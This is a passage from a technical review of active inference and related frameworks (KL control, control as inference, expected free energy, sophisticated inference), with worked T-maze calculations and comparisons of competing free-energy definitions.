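Here R(x) is the cost of state x alone, and x' is the next state. This equation is linear and requires no search over actions. An agent can solve it in one backward pass from the final time, using the same arithmetic as inference about a chain of hidden states.

Kappen and colleagues tested the method on a block-stacking task, in which an agent moves one block at a time to a neighbouring position on a ring. When the task was to move a tower to the opposite side of a four-position ring, the solution gave equal probability to moving the first block left or right. Exact inference soon became impractical, since four blocks on six positions required about 15 gigabytes of memory. One approximate method found a correct plan in every test with four positions but failed on larger rings. A slower one succeeded in every test of this kind.

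The method's main limitation is that it must penalise steering by the KL divergence from the system's natural behaviour. An engineer concerned with a robot's electricity use or joint wear may need quite a different penalty. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen (2014), in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, add that the method's direct use is limited when states and actions are continuous, so their agent infers a simpler set of discrete states from the continuous ones and plans over those.

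### Inferring an action from success

Another way to combine goals with predictions is to add a variable to the model. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each moment a yes-or-no *optimality variable*, O, whose probability of being "yes" depends on the reward r for the current state and action:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The agent then infers which actions are probable given that O is 1 at every moment, a method called *control as inference*. Because exp(r) is treated as a probability, it can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) meets this condition by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes using exp(r) as a weight instead of a probability, which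 removes the restriction.

Suppose three actions lead with certainty to the outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0. After subtracting 2, the rewards are 0, -1 and -2, and the probabilities of success are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. If the agent starts with no preference among the actions, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This posterior over actions is the preference distribution p~. Scaling up the rewards concentrates it on the best action, and in the limit the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximiser.

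For a sequence of actions, the posterior probability of a path given success is proportional to its probability under the model times the exponential of its total reward. If chance affects what happens, conditioning on success makes the agent too optimistic about its luck. To correct this, Levine keeps the agent's model of its surroundings fixed and adjusts only its policy, which then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this approach underlies the reinforcement-learning algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) and some methods that language models use when producing answers.

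The extra variable lets the agent weigh how good each outcome is by how likely it is. The agent could instead condition directly on the outcomes it desires, for example by drawing a goal at random from p~ and inferring which action would have led to it. Gottwald and Braun object that this ignores how achievable the goal is. Suppose that a safe action always gives the middle outcome, while a risky one gives the best outcome 1% of the time and the worst otherwise. Only the risky action can produce the best or worst outcome, so an agent that draws goals from p~ takes it with probability 0.755, even though its expected utility is 0.02. An agent that conditions on success takes the safe action with probability 0.719.

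Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two frameworks differ in where they encode value. Control as inference adds a variable for success and leaves the rest of the model as an unbiased description of the world. Active inference instead biases the model's prior over observations, so that the model predicts what the agent prefers. This reduces flexibility somewhat, because observations have to carry both information and value. But it also gives active inference a term that rewards seeking information, whereas control as inference explores only by making actions more random.

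The boundary is less clear in practice. Millidge and colleagues show that putting the bias in the likelihood instead of the prior turns active inference into control as inference for an agent that can observe states directly. They also note that standard active inference is equivalent to KL control when states are fully observable. Gottwald and Braun identify a 2018 version, which multiplies p~ directly into the generative model, as control as inference with ln p~ as the reward. Predicting how an active-inference agent will behave therefore requires knowing which version it uses.

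### Utility minus the cost of deciding

The other free energy in decision theory keeps utility out of the model altogether. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with an antelope that has to flee from a predator. If it considered every possible path before running, it would probably be eaten. They propose that an agent with limited resources maximises

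E_p[u(x)] - (1/b) KL[p || p0]

where p0 describes how the agent would behave without deliberating and p how it behaves afterwards. The divergence measures how much deliberation has changed its behaviour, and 1/b is the price of each nat of change.

Ortega and Braun derive this cost from three assumptions: the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on their probabilities, the costs of successive steps add up, and less probable results have higher costs. Only a cost proportional to -ln p, where p is the probability of the result, satisfies all three. They compare deliberation to compressing a gas, where confining a single molecule to a smaller part of a box takes work proportional to the same logarithm.

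The best p is p0(x) exp(b u(x)) / Z. With equal starting probabilities, utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and b = 1, the probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The agent's expected utility is 1.575, and subtracting a deliberation penalty of 0.266 leaves 1.309. Making certain of the best outcome would raise the penalty to 1.099 and leave only 0.901. As deliberation is penalised less, the agent approaches a perfect maximiser, and as it is penalised more, the agent falls back on p0.

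The three probabilities therefore mean something different here. An active-inference agent that matches p~ gets the worst outcome 9% of the time because that is its target. Ortega and Braun's agent always prefers the best outcome, but gets the worst one 9% of the time because avoiding it completely would take too much effort. Its behaviour would improve if it had more time to think, whereas the active-inference agent would have no reason to change because it already matches its target.

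Gottwald and Braun show that a change of notation converts either free energy into the other, although only Ortega and Braun's explains b, as a consequence of the limit on the agent's resources. They also acknowledge weaknesses in the resource theory. The resources it counts depend only on where deliberation starts and ends. Finding the best trade-off could also be harder than the original decision, and would need resources too. They suggest treating the theory as a description of how agents behave, without assuming that agents calculate the trade-off.

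### Does the translation only rename the problem?

In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) extend the case against reward functions by moving costs into the agent's prior beliefs about how one state follows another. The agent then expects to keep costs low and acts to fulfil this expectation.

Their first construction starts from the best policy for a given reward function. They give the agent a prior belief, held with certainty, that states will follow one another as they would under this policy. The agent then chooses the action whose sensory result is most probable under this belief, which is the action the policy prescribes. A prior can therefore reproduce any optimal policy, but somebody has to find the policy before writing it into the prior, just as an optimiser found the route for the 2009 mountain car. Gottwald and Braun make a similar complaint about later models,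 in which a specially designed value function sets the prior probability of each action. In their view, this presupposes optimal behaviour.

In the second construction, Friston and colleagues specify only the state the agent should expect to end in, and the agent infers the actions that would take it there. They tested this on the mountain car problem, with positions and velocities divided into 1,024 states, five levels of force and 16 time steps. The agent knew how the car moved and had a prior belief that the car would finish at rest at the parking place. Unlike the 2009 agent, it found the route itself, inferring that it should first back away from the parking place, and it reached the goal.

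The objection therefore succeeds against the first construction but not the second, where the agent solves a real planning problem. The second construction still has a reward function in effect, because a prior over final states is equivalent to a reward for the final state equal to the logarithm of its probability. But the agent can now solve the problem with techniques developed for inference, which can be a practical advantage, as KL control and control as inference show. This advantage isn't specific to free energy, since, as Gottwald and Braun point out, an agent can infer actions without it.

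Friston and colleagues also claim that priors can express goals that value functions can't. An agent that only moves to states of higher value can never go round in a circle, as walking and writing require, but a prior over movements can easily specify circular ones. This is a good argument against relying on the values of single states, but not against utility in general, because any prior over whole paths corresponds to a utility function over whole paths, which can rank circular paths highest.

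More fundamentally, they argue that the usual notion of value is circular. Saying that an animal behaves optimally because it maximises value explains nothing if value is defined as whatever its behaviour maximises. They propose instead that "value is evidence", meaning that the value of an observed state is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's model. An animal that seeks valuable states is therefore gathering evidence for its model. Learning adjusts the model's priors over a lifetime, and natural selection may adjust them over generations.

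The charge of circularity is serious for a biologist who infers an animal's values from its behaviour, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who writes down a reward function before the robot has done anything. Economists face the same difficulty as the biologist and, as Gottwald and Braun describe, usually respond by requiring choices to satisfy certain consistency rules. Real choices can break these rules, so the theory can fail a test. A probability distribution has no such restriction and can fit any behaviour. If we say that an animal seeks a state because its model makes the state probable, and we know this only because the animal is often in that state, our explanation is still circular. To avoid this, a researcher needs evidence about the model that doesn't come from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

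## How does an agent plan with expected free energy?

A preference distribution specifies which outcomes an agent should bring about, but not how. The agent may also first need to find out what state the world is in. Active-inference agents handle both problems by giving each plan a single score, called its *expected free energy* (G), and favouring plans with low scores.

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) simulates a rat that starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Suppose that food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and that the other arm gives a mild shock. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the food. The rat can make only two moves and cannot leave an arm after entering it, so it should visit the cue first and then go to the arm it indicates.

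### The parts of the model

The T-maze is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). In a decision process, the agent chooses an action at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent's observations may not reveal the state. Standard POMDPs also include rewards, but Torresan and colleagues leave them out because preferences replace them in active inference.

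Each state of the T-maze combines one of four locations for the rat with one of two for the food, which makes eight states. The agent has four components:

| Component | What it contains | In the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | The probability of each observation in each state | At the foot of the T, the cue shows where the food is |
| B, the transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | The rat goes where it chooses, unless it is already in an arm, and the food never moves |
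| C, the preferences | The preference distribution p~ over observations | Food is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a shock |
| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each state at the start | The rat is at the centre, and the food is equally likely to be on either side |

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) uses A, B and D in the same way, but the meaning of C varies more between papers. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, for example, C stands for the prior over the paths that states can take.

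### One cycle of perception, planning and action

The agent begins each cycle by updating its belief about the current state. It uses B to predict the current state from its previous belief, then applies Bayes' rule to its new observation, which gives the belief with the lowest variational free energy. At the centre, the rat gives each side a probability of 0.5, and it becomes certain of the side once it has seen the cue.

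Next, the agent predicts what would happen under each plan. It applies B once for each action in the plan to predict the states, then applies A to predict the observations. If the rat goes straight to the left arm, it predicts food or a shock with equal probability.

The agent then calculates G for each plan and turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*:

p(plan) = exp(-g G(plan)) / (sum of exp(-g G) over all plans)

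The precision g sets how strongly the agent favours the best plan. When g is zero, all plans are equally probable, and when it is very large, the agent almost always picks the plan with the lowest G. In *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017), the agent infers g along with everything else it infers.

Some versions add one term for habits and another for how well each plan accounts for past observations. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) point out in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* that the second term matters only if the agent's habits link its future actions to its past ones.

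The agent performs only one action before it starts the next cycle, and researchers differ on how it should choose that action. The agent of van Oostrum and colleagues picks a plan at random, weighted by the plans' probabilities, then performs the first action and discards the rest. For each possible action, the agent of Torresan and colleagues adds up the probabilities of all plans in which that action comes next, then performs the action with the highest total. Both agents make a new plan after every observation, so they can respond to what they learn even though each plan is a fixed sequence.

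Finally, the agent can update the model itself, usually at the end of a trial. It keeps a count for each possibility, called a *Dirichlet* count, and uses the proportions as probabilities. Suppose the rat starts with one count each for food on the left and food on the right. After three trials with food on the left, the counts are 4 and 1, so it starts the next trial with a probability of 0.8 for the left. If the rat is unsure where the food was, it divides the new count according to its belief, for example 0.7 to the left and 0.3 to the right. It can learn A and B in the same way.

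### What expected free energy measures

The definition of G closely resembles that of variational free energy:

G(plan) = E[ln q(s|plan) - ln p~(o,s)]

Expected free energy, G, differs from variational free energy in two ways. Its average covers future observations as well as states, and its model p~(o,s) makes preferred outcomes probable. Researchers dispute whether an agent that minimises variational free energy must also minimise G.

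To see what G rewards, write p~(o,s) as p~(o) times p~(s|o). The second factor is the belief that someone would form after observation o if they started from the preferences. Friston and colleagues (2017) replace a posterior of this kind with q(s|o,plan), the belief the agent expects to hold after the observation. This gives

G ≈ -E[ln p~(o)] - E[KL[q(s|o,plan) || q(s|plan)]]

The average of ln p~(o) is the plan's *pragmatic value*, which is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The average divergence is the plan's *epistemic value*, or expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects its belief to change. G is the negative of their sum, so an agent can lower G by choosing a plan that it expects to bring preferred observations or new information.

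The replacement leaves out a term, the expected divergence of q(s|o,plan) from p~(s|o). This term is never negative, so the approximation can only make G too low. The error is zero if observations fully reveal the state, but it can be large if they reveal little. For example, if an agent prefers to be warm with probability 0.9, expects to be warm with probability 0.5, and can't sense temperature, the missing term is 0.511 nats. If this agent had preferences only over observations, it would have no reason to avoid being cold.

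Epistemic value has another form. The information that observations give about states equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Substituting this into the approximate formula gives

G = KL[q(o|plan) || p~(o)] + E[H[p(o|s)]]

The first term is *risk*, the divergence of predicted observations from preferred ones. The second is *ambiguity*, the average unpredictability of observations when the state is known. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that their sum exactly equals the version with pragmatic and epistemic value, so the only approximation is the replaced posterior. A designer can avoid that approximation by stating preferences over hidden states, because adding ambiguity to the divergence between predicted and preferred states gives the original G. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) uses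 both forms and treats the difference between them as small.

The ambiguity term keeps the agent from mistaking noise for information. Random static on a screen is very unpredictable, but knowing the state of the world doesn't make it any easier to predict, so watching it has no epistemic value. Friston and colleagues (2017) give the example of a noisy discotheque, which such an agent would avoid.

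An agent that is still learning its model can also gain information about the model's parameters. The usual approach is to subtract a *novelty* term from G. Novelty is the expected divergence between the agent's beliefs about the parameters after and before an observation. Torresan and colleagues include one such term for A and another for B. Novelty shrinks as the agent gathers observations, so familiar places attract it less. In the approximation that Friston and colleagues (2020) use, a state with two equally likely observations has a novelty of 0.25 nats when the agent has one count for each observation, and 0.025 nats when it has ten for each.

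Friston and colleagues simulated this effect with a rat in an 8 × 8 maze. The rat knew nothing about where it might get a shock and had no preferred location. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square. A rat without the novelty term moved once, returned to its starting square and stayed there. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* extends the idea to the information an agent expects to gain about the structure of its model, such as which of several possible rules governs a game.

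### The T-maze in numbers

Let food, nothing and a shock have utilities of 2, 0 and -2. The exponentials of these utilities sum to 8.524, so the three outcomes have surprisals of 0.143, 2.143 and 4.143 nats under p~. The rat has no preference among the readings of the cue, including no reading at all, so the reading's surprisal under p~ adds the same constant to every score, and we can leave it out.

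If the rat looks only one move ahead, its options score as follows:

| First move | Expected surprisal | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 2.143 | 0 | 2.143 |
| Enter either arm | 2.143 | 0.693 | 1.450 |
| Visit the cue | 2.143 | 0.693 | 1.450 |

An arm gives food or a shock with equal probability, so its expected surprisal is the average of 0.143 and 4.143, which is 2.143. The cue has the same expected surprisal, because the rat is certain to get neither there. Both moves also reveal which side has the food, and since the two sides are equally likely, this provides ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. The rat is therefore indifferent between visiting the cue and entering an arm blindly. With a precision of 1, the softmax gives the cue and each arm a probability of 0.286 and the centre 0.143.

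A less reliable cue would be less attractive. In the simulations by Friston and colleagues (2020), the cue was right 95% of the time. In this example, that level of reliability would add 0.199 nats of ambiguity and raise the cue's score to 1.648.

Looking two moves ahead doesn't help if the agent scores fixed plans one step at a time. "Cue, then left arm", "left arm, then stay" and "cue, then cue again" all score 1.450 for each step, or 2.900 in total. They tie because the usual calculation predicts the second step without accounting for what the rat will have learned from the first. It therefore counts the same information twice, and scores the left arm as a gamble even after the rat has read the cue.

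The worked example by van Oostrum and colleagues shows the same problem. In their slightly different T-maze, the arms give the expected outcome 98% of the time, so they are a little less informative than the cue. The most probable plan is to visit the cue twice. Plans that begin with the cue have a total probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for each arm, so an agent that draws its plan at random will enter an arm without seeing the cue more than half the time. If it visits the cue first, it makes a new plan and most probably goes to the correct arm.

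The scores change once the rat takes into account that it can choose its second move after seeing the result of the first:

| First move | Second move | First step | Second step | Total G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | The arm it indicates | 1.450 | 0.143 | 1.593 |
| Cue | Cue again | 1.450 | 2.143 | 3.593 |
| Either arm | Stay there | 1.450 | 2.143 | 3.593 |
| Centre | Either arm | 2.143 | 1.450 | 3.593 |

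Once it has read the cue, the rat can go to the food with certainty, so the surprisal at the second step is only 0.143. A rat that entered an arm has learned just as much about where the food is, but it can't leave the arm to use that knowledge. It will get the same outcome again, good or bad, so the average surprisal is still 2.143.

Epistemic value is 0.693 for both courses of action, so it doesn't contribute to the advantage of 2 nats. Without the epistemic term, the totals would be 2.286 and 4.286, and the cue would still be better by 2. Information helps here because the rat can act on it.

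Strictly speaking, "go to the cue, then to the arm it indicates" is a policy, not a plan, because the second action depends on an observation. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, calls the usual scoring of fixed plans "open-loop" because it ignores that the agent can update its beliefs along the way. An agent that plans for those updates seeks useful information even if it cares only about reward. Wei proves a bound on how much reward an agent loses by minimising G instead of planning for the updates, and interprets epistemic value as partly compensating for the open-loop agent's failure to account for them.

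The cue also loses its value as the rat learns. Let P be the probability that the food is on the left. Going left and staying there gives two steps with an expected utility of 2(2P - 1) each, while visiting the cue first gives one step with a utility of 2. Both options reveal the same information, so going straight to the left arm is better when P is above 0.75. A rat that began with one count for each side would pass this threshold after three trials in a row with food on the left.

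In the 2016 simulation, the food changed sides for the first couple of trials and then stayed on the left. The agent visited the cue for about 20 trials before it started going directly to the food. Its beliefs changed slowly because it started with the equivalent of eight earlier trials for each side.

### Sophisticated inference

*Sophisticated inference* builds the agent's future learning into the score. Economists use "sophistication" for having beliefs about one's own or other people's beliefs, and a sophisticated agent in this sense asks what it would believe after each possible observation, and what it would then do. Friston and colleagues (2020) calculate G recursively:

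G(action now) = G of the next step alone + average G of the actions that would follow

The average covers the possible next observations and the actions the agent might choose after each one. The agent updates its belief separately for each imagined observation, so it never counts the same information twice. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the recursion to cooperation by alternating between the agent's own actions and another agent's.

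The total of 1.593 is correct only if the rat always makes the best second move. Friston and colleagues instead weight later actions by their softmax probabilities. With a precision of 1, the rat would go to the correct arm with a probability of 0.776 after reading the cue, so visiting the cue scores 2.070. This is still far better than the 3.593 for entering an arm.

Friston and colleagues compared an agent that looked one move ahead with one that looked two moves ahead in a similar T-maze, with the food always on the left after the first few trials. Both visited the cue at first, but the one-step agent was less sure that it should. Because it underestimated the value of the cue, it first went directly to the food at trial 10, while the two-step agent did so at trial 16. When the researchers made the cue slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1, the one-step agent stayed at the centre and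 learned nothing, while the two-step agent still visited the cue and later went directly to the food.

Looking further ahead also helped when there was nothing to learn. In another simulation, a rat knew which squares of an 8 × 8 maze would give it a shock and wanted to reach the centre. Rats that planned one or three moves ahead got stuck behind a barrier of unpleasant squares near the target. A rat that planned four moves ahead took the shortest route, even though this sometimes led away from the centre. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) likewise concludes that sophisticated agents should greatly outperform standard ones in most reward-maximising tasks.

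Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that for tasks in which an agent gathers evidence and then commits to a decision, minimising the recursive score is the same as maximising expected reward plus expected information gain. Information is measured in nats and has a weight of exactly 1. Cooper and Velasquez present this as removing the need to tune the weight. However, they enter rewards into the score directly, so the designer still sets the balance between reward and information by choosing the scale of the rewards, just as a designer does by choosing b when turning utilities into a preference distribution.

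### The cost of looking ahead

The T-maze has four actions and therefore only 16 two-move plans, of which the 2016 simulation considered ten. Ten moves would allow more than a million plans. Recursive scoring takes even more computation because the agent must also consider every observation that might follow each action. With four actions and four possible observations per move, ten moves produce about a trillion branches. Cooper and Velasquez found that their agent could search only two moves ahead in a task with eleven rocks of unknown quality on an 11 × 11 grid, since a third move would have taken orders of magnitude longer.

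Friston and colleagues (2020) reduce the computation by abandoning a branch when the probability of its action or observation falls below 1/16. The agent may then discard an action that looks bad at first but leads to a good outcome. Suppose that visiting the cue in the T-maze example carried a penalty of 1.9. Visiting the cue would have a probability of 0.056 if the agent judged it on the first step alone. This is below 1/16, so the agent would drop it. Yet visiting the cue and then the correct arm would have a total score of 3.493, slightly better than any alternative.

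*On efficient computation in active inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) uses *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the final step, as in KL control. The agent doesn't have to recalculate the same ending for every plan that leads to it, and Paul and colleagues report that this reduces computation by orders of magnitude. The method is simplest when the agent can observe the state, because it can then store one best action for each state and time. When the state is hidden, the best action depends on the agent's belief, and beliefs vary continuously, so a finite table can't list them all.

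## Does minimising free energy imply minimising expected free energy?

A rat that visits the cue in the T-maze lowers its expected free energy, G, because G includes a reward for gaining information. A designer might include this reward simply because it is useful, much as reinforcement-learning researchers add exploration bonuses to a reward function. Proponents of active inference have made the stronger claim that an agent which minimises variational free energy must also favour plans with low G. If they are right, designers don't need to add curiosity separately, because it follows from the same principle as perception.

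### The consistency argument

Millidge and colleagues trace the usual argument to papers by Friston and collaborators from 2015 and 2019. It starts from the assumptions that an agent minimises free energy in everything it does and that its choice of plan depends on its prior beliefs about which plans it will follow. If the agent did not expect to follow plans that minimise free energy, it would choose other plans, and so would not be a free-energy minimiser. The only consistent prior therefore makes plans with low free energy probable. The agent doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it has to use an expected value, which is assumed to be G.

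The argument covers only agents that have beliefs about their own plans. The agent that shivers when cold minimises free energy from moment to moment without planning, so it has no prior over plans that could be inconsistent. For agents that do plan, the argument needs a definition of the free energy of a future, and Millidge and colleagues deny that G is the natural choice.

### The free energy of the future

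Variational free energy compares the generative model with the belief an agent holds after an observation. To extend it to a future observation, Millidge and colleagues keep this comparison and average it over the observations the agent expects under a plan. They call the result the *free energy of the future*, or FEF:

FEF(plan) = E[ln q(s|o,plan) - ln p~(o,s)]

Expected free energy has almost the same definition:

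G(plan) = E[ln q(s|plan) - ln p~(o,s)]

The only difference is that G uses the belief the agent holds before the observation, while FEF uses the belief it expects to hold afterwards. Subtracting one from the other removes the model and leaves

FEF - G = E[ln q(s|o,plan) - ln q(s|plan)]

The right-hand side is the expected information gain. G is therefore the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, whatever the agent's preferences are.

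To see how FEF itself treats information, write p~(o,s) as p~(o|s) times q(s|plan). This gives

FEF = -E[ln p~(o|s)] + E[KL[q(s|o,plan) || q(s|plan)]]

These are the two terms of ordinary variational free energy, negative accuracy and complexity, averaged over future observations. When an agent looks ahead, its prior is what it currently predicts, so complexity measures how much it expects to learn. An agent that minimises FEF is therefore penalised for gaining information, whereas one that minimises G is rewarded for it. Millidge and colleagues note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković proposed an equivalent quantity, the "predicted free energy", in 2018.

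How much the penalty matters depends on the rest of the model. Suppose an agent has preferences over hidden states and can go to either of two equally good locations. One has a cue that reveals which of two equally likely states the world is in. FEF is 0.693 nats higher for going there, so the agent avoids the cue. If the agent instead has preferences over observations, and p~(o,s) is p~(o) times the agent's own posterior, as in the usual approximation of G, better accuracy exactly cancels the penalty. FEF then equals the expected surprisal, and the agent is indifferent to information for its own sake.

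Such an agent may still visit the cue as a means to an end, as the rat in the T-maze does if it plans what it will do after reading the cue. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration has to connect several time steps in this way and include learning, but they score each step separately in their own analysis.

### Why G is not generally an upper bound

The free energy principle gives surprisal a special status, and agents minimise variational free energy because it is an upper bound on surprisal. The same reasoning works for FEF:

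FEF = expected surprisal + posterior error

The posterior error is the expected divergence of the agent's belief after the observation from the posterior of the biased model. It is never negative, so FEF can't be lower than the expected surprisal. For G, the equation is

G = expected surprisal + posterior error - expected information gain

G is an upper bound on expected surprisal only if the posterior error is at least as large as the information gain. Otherwise it is a lower bound, and an agent can reduce G while expected surprisal rises. For example, if one action has an expected surprisal of 2.143 nats and reveals nothing, while another has an expected surprisal of 2.5 nats and an information gain of 0.693 nats, then with no posterior error G is 2.143 for the first and 1.807 for the second. The agent therefore chooses the second action, even though its expected surprisal is higher.

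Millidge and colleagues expect G to be a lower bound in most cases, because inference reduces the posterior error and the agent seeks out information. But this error can remain even when the agent makes no mistake in inference. The agent that prefers to be warm but can't sense temperature has a posterior error of 0.511 nats and gains no information, so its G is above the expected surprisal.

Some derivations try to avoid the problem by assuming that q(s|o,plan) equals q(s|plan), which immediately turns FEF into G. Under this assumption, observations never change the agent's beliefs about states, so the information gain that the derivation was supposed to explain is zero. Kenny finds the same flaw in the usual derivation of G as pragmatic plus epistemic value. That derivation combines the assumption with another approximation, and together they make states and observations statistically independent.

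A defender of G can answer that as the agent learns, its expected information gain falls towards zero, G approaches the expected surprisal, and the agent may end up with less surprisal than if it had never explored. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but point out that it is also the standard justification for exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning. They do not object to using G. They limit their conclusion to models with discrete time steps, and leave open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires an agent to minimise. If it does not require G, they suggest, designers could try other motives, such as *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions influence what it will later observe.

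### Matching the predicted future to the desired one

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, or FEEF:

FEEF(plan) = KL[q(o,s|plan) || p~(o,s)]

This is the divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it desires. The starting assumption is now that agents act to make these two futures match, rather than that they minimise surprisal.

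With FEEF, the agent can use one quantity for both perception and planning. Once an observation has occurred, there are no possible observations left to average over, and FEEF becomes variational free energy, provided that the agent doesn't wish its current observation were different. G doesn't reduce to variational free energy like this, so Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could argue the free energy principle requires FEEF. However, FEEF requires the agent to have an accurate model for its predictions as well as a biased one for its desires.

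FEEF contains the same information-gain term as G, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that it leads to the same curiosity. But FEEF also lacks the ambiguity term, and this changes what the agent is curious about. The quantities compare as follows, if preferences over observations come with the agent's own posterior and preferences over states come with the ordinary likelihood:

| | Preferences over observations | Preferences over states |
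|---|---|---|
| FEF | Expected surprisal | Risk + ambiguity + information gain |
| G | Expected surprisal - information gain | Risk + ambiguity |
| FEEF | Expected surprisal - information gain - ambiguity | Risk |

Information gain and ambiguity add up to the entropy of the predicted observations. An agent that minimises FEEF with preferences over observations is therefore drawn to unpredictable observations whether or not they are informative. In the T-maze, where the rat has no preference among the cue's readings, a single visit to the cue scores as follows:

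| Reliability of the cue | FEF | G | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.143 | 1.450 | 1.450 |
| 95% | 2.143 | 1.648 | 1.450 |
| 50% | 2.143 | 2.143 | 1.450 |

Staying at the centre scores 2.143 on all three measures. A cue that is right half the time carries no information, yet the FEEF agent values it as highly as a perfect cue and prefers watching it to staying at the centre. Only G distinguishes an informative cue from a useless one. Millidge and colleagues describe the extra term in FEEF as a further drive to explore, but here it makes the agent seek noise. Because FEEF is a divergence, it also leads agents to match their preference distribution rather than get the best outcome as often as they can.

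In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Danijar Hafner and colleagues, including Friston, extend the idea by treating perception and action as ways of reducing the divergence of the actual joint distribution of observations and hidden variables from a target distribution. Kenny reports that many well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms become special cases, each with its own constraints. The framework is general because it doesn't specify the target distribution, which someone still has to choose.

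Kenny also uses the framework to connect the divergence to curiosity. The joint divergence is at least as large as the mismatch between observations and the target, minus the information gain. Kenny concludes that minimising the divergence can be expected to increase information gain, but is not guaranteed to. For example, the coin flip lowers the divergence as much as the perfect cue does but provides no information.

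### Generalised free energy

In 2019 Thomas Parr and Friston proposed another single quantity for perception and planning, the *generalised free energy*. In the form that Millidge and colleagues give, it is

GFE = E[ln q(o) + ln q(s) - ln p~(o,s)]

where p~(o,s) is proportional to p(o|s) p(s) p~(o). The agent keeps its ordinary likelihood and prior, and its preferences are an additional factor. It treats future observations as hidden variables about which it can have beliefs.

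For a past observation, this formula gives variational free energy plus a constant. For a future observation, if the belief q(s) matches the model's prediction p(s), it gives expected surprisal minus information gain, which is G. The generalised free energy therefore seems to be what the consistency argument requires.

However, it does so by treating observations and states in two ways. Inside the logarithms, the belief is the product of q(o) and q(s), as if the two were independent. The average must let them depend on each other, because otherwise observations would give no information about states. An ordinary variational free energy uses the same belief in both places. With a single joint belief q(o,s), the formula becomes a joint divergence, and under the same assumptions it equals the expected surprisal, with no reward for information. The generalised free energy is this divergence minus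 the information gain. It covers perception and planning in one formula, but subtracts the same term that separates G from the free energy of the future.

### The search for a root definition

Researchers write G in several ways and often treat them as equivalent. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, looked for one definition from which they could derive four common versions:

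- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- pragmatic value plus information gain, with the signs reversed
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- the expected energy of the desired future minus the entropy of the predicted states

They distinguish the *forecast*, which is the distribution the agent predicts, from the *target*, which is the distribution it wants. They also assume that the target has the same likelihood as the agent's model, so the agent wants each state to produce the observations it normally produces.

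Under this assumption, the first two versions are equal and so are the last two, but the first two can be lower than the last two. If the root definition is risk over observations plus ambiguity, the versions based on states are upper bounds on it, so an agent can minimise them instead. If the root definition is risk over states plus ambiguity, the versions based on observations are only lower bounds, so minimising them doesn't guarantee that the root quantity is low.

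Champion and colleagues found a justification in the literature only for risk over states plus ambiguity, from which only two of the four versions of expected free energy can be derived. That justification assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time. It doesn't cover the smaller quantity, risk over observations plus ambiguity. All four versions can be derived from this quantity, but the case for it rests on its intuitive appeal.

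The shared likelihood also restricts what an agent can prefer. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and a sensor indicates the correct state 60% of the time. The first observation has a probability of 0.6 if the target makes the first state certain and 0.4 if it makes the second state certain, and no preference over states can take the probability outside this range. A designer who wants it to be 0.8 would need to give the two states probabilities of 2 and -1, which is impossible.

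The first version of the paper presented this as a general limit on preferences over observations. The revised version applies it only to agents that need preferences over both states and observations, and stresses that working agents with only one kind of preference are coherent. The restriction disappears if every observation identifies one state without error, because then all four versions have the same value. Champion and colleagues consider it safer to state preferences over states, but this can be difficult when a neural network learns the states and nobody knows what they represent.

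Champion and colleagues also discuss a 2023 attempt by Friston and colleagues to derive G from physics. The derivation works for systems with almost no random fluctuations, whose states can be inferred almost perfectly from observations. Such systems have almost no ambiguity, so the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous conditions and thus behave like one of these systems. The derivation therefore covers only cases where the term makes no difference, and Champion and colleagues say it leaves the link between the two free energies open in general. They also report that researchers now recognise the two as very different, and list Friston's own 2023 work among the papers that discuss this.

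### Planning without expected free energy

Kenny gives up G altogether and uses a single divergence, KL[q(s,o) || p(s,o)], over whole sequences of past and future states and observations. The belief q has to satisfy two constraints. Past observations must have the values the agent actually observed, and each future observation must depend on its state as the model's likelihood specifies. The divergence then splits into two parts:

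variational free energy of the past + KL[q(future states) || p(future states)]

The agent predicts the future states under each plan, measures how far they diverge from its preferred distribution, and follows the plan with the smallest divergence.

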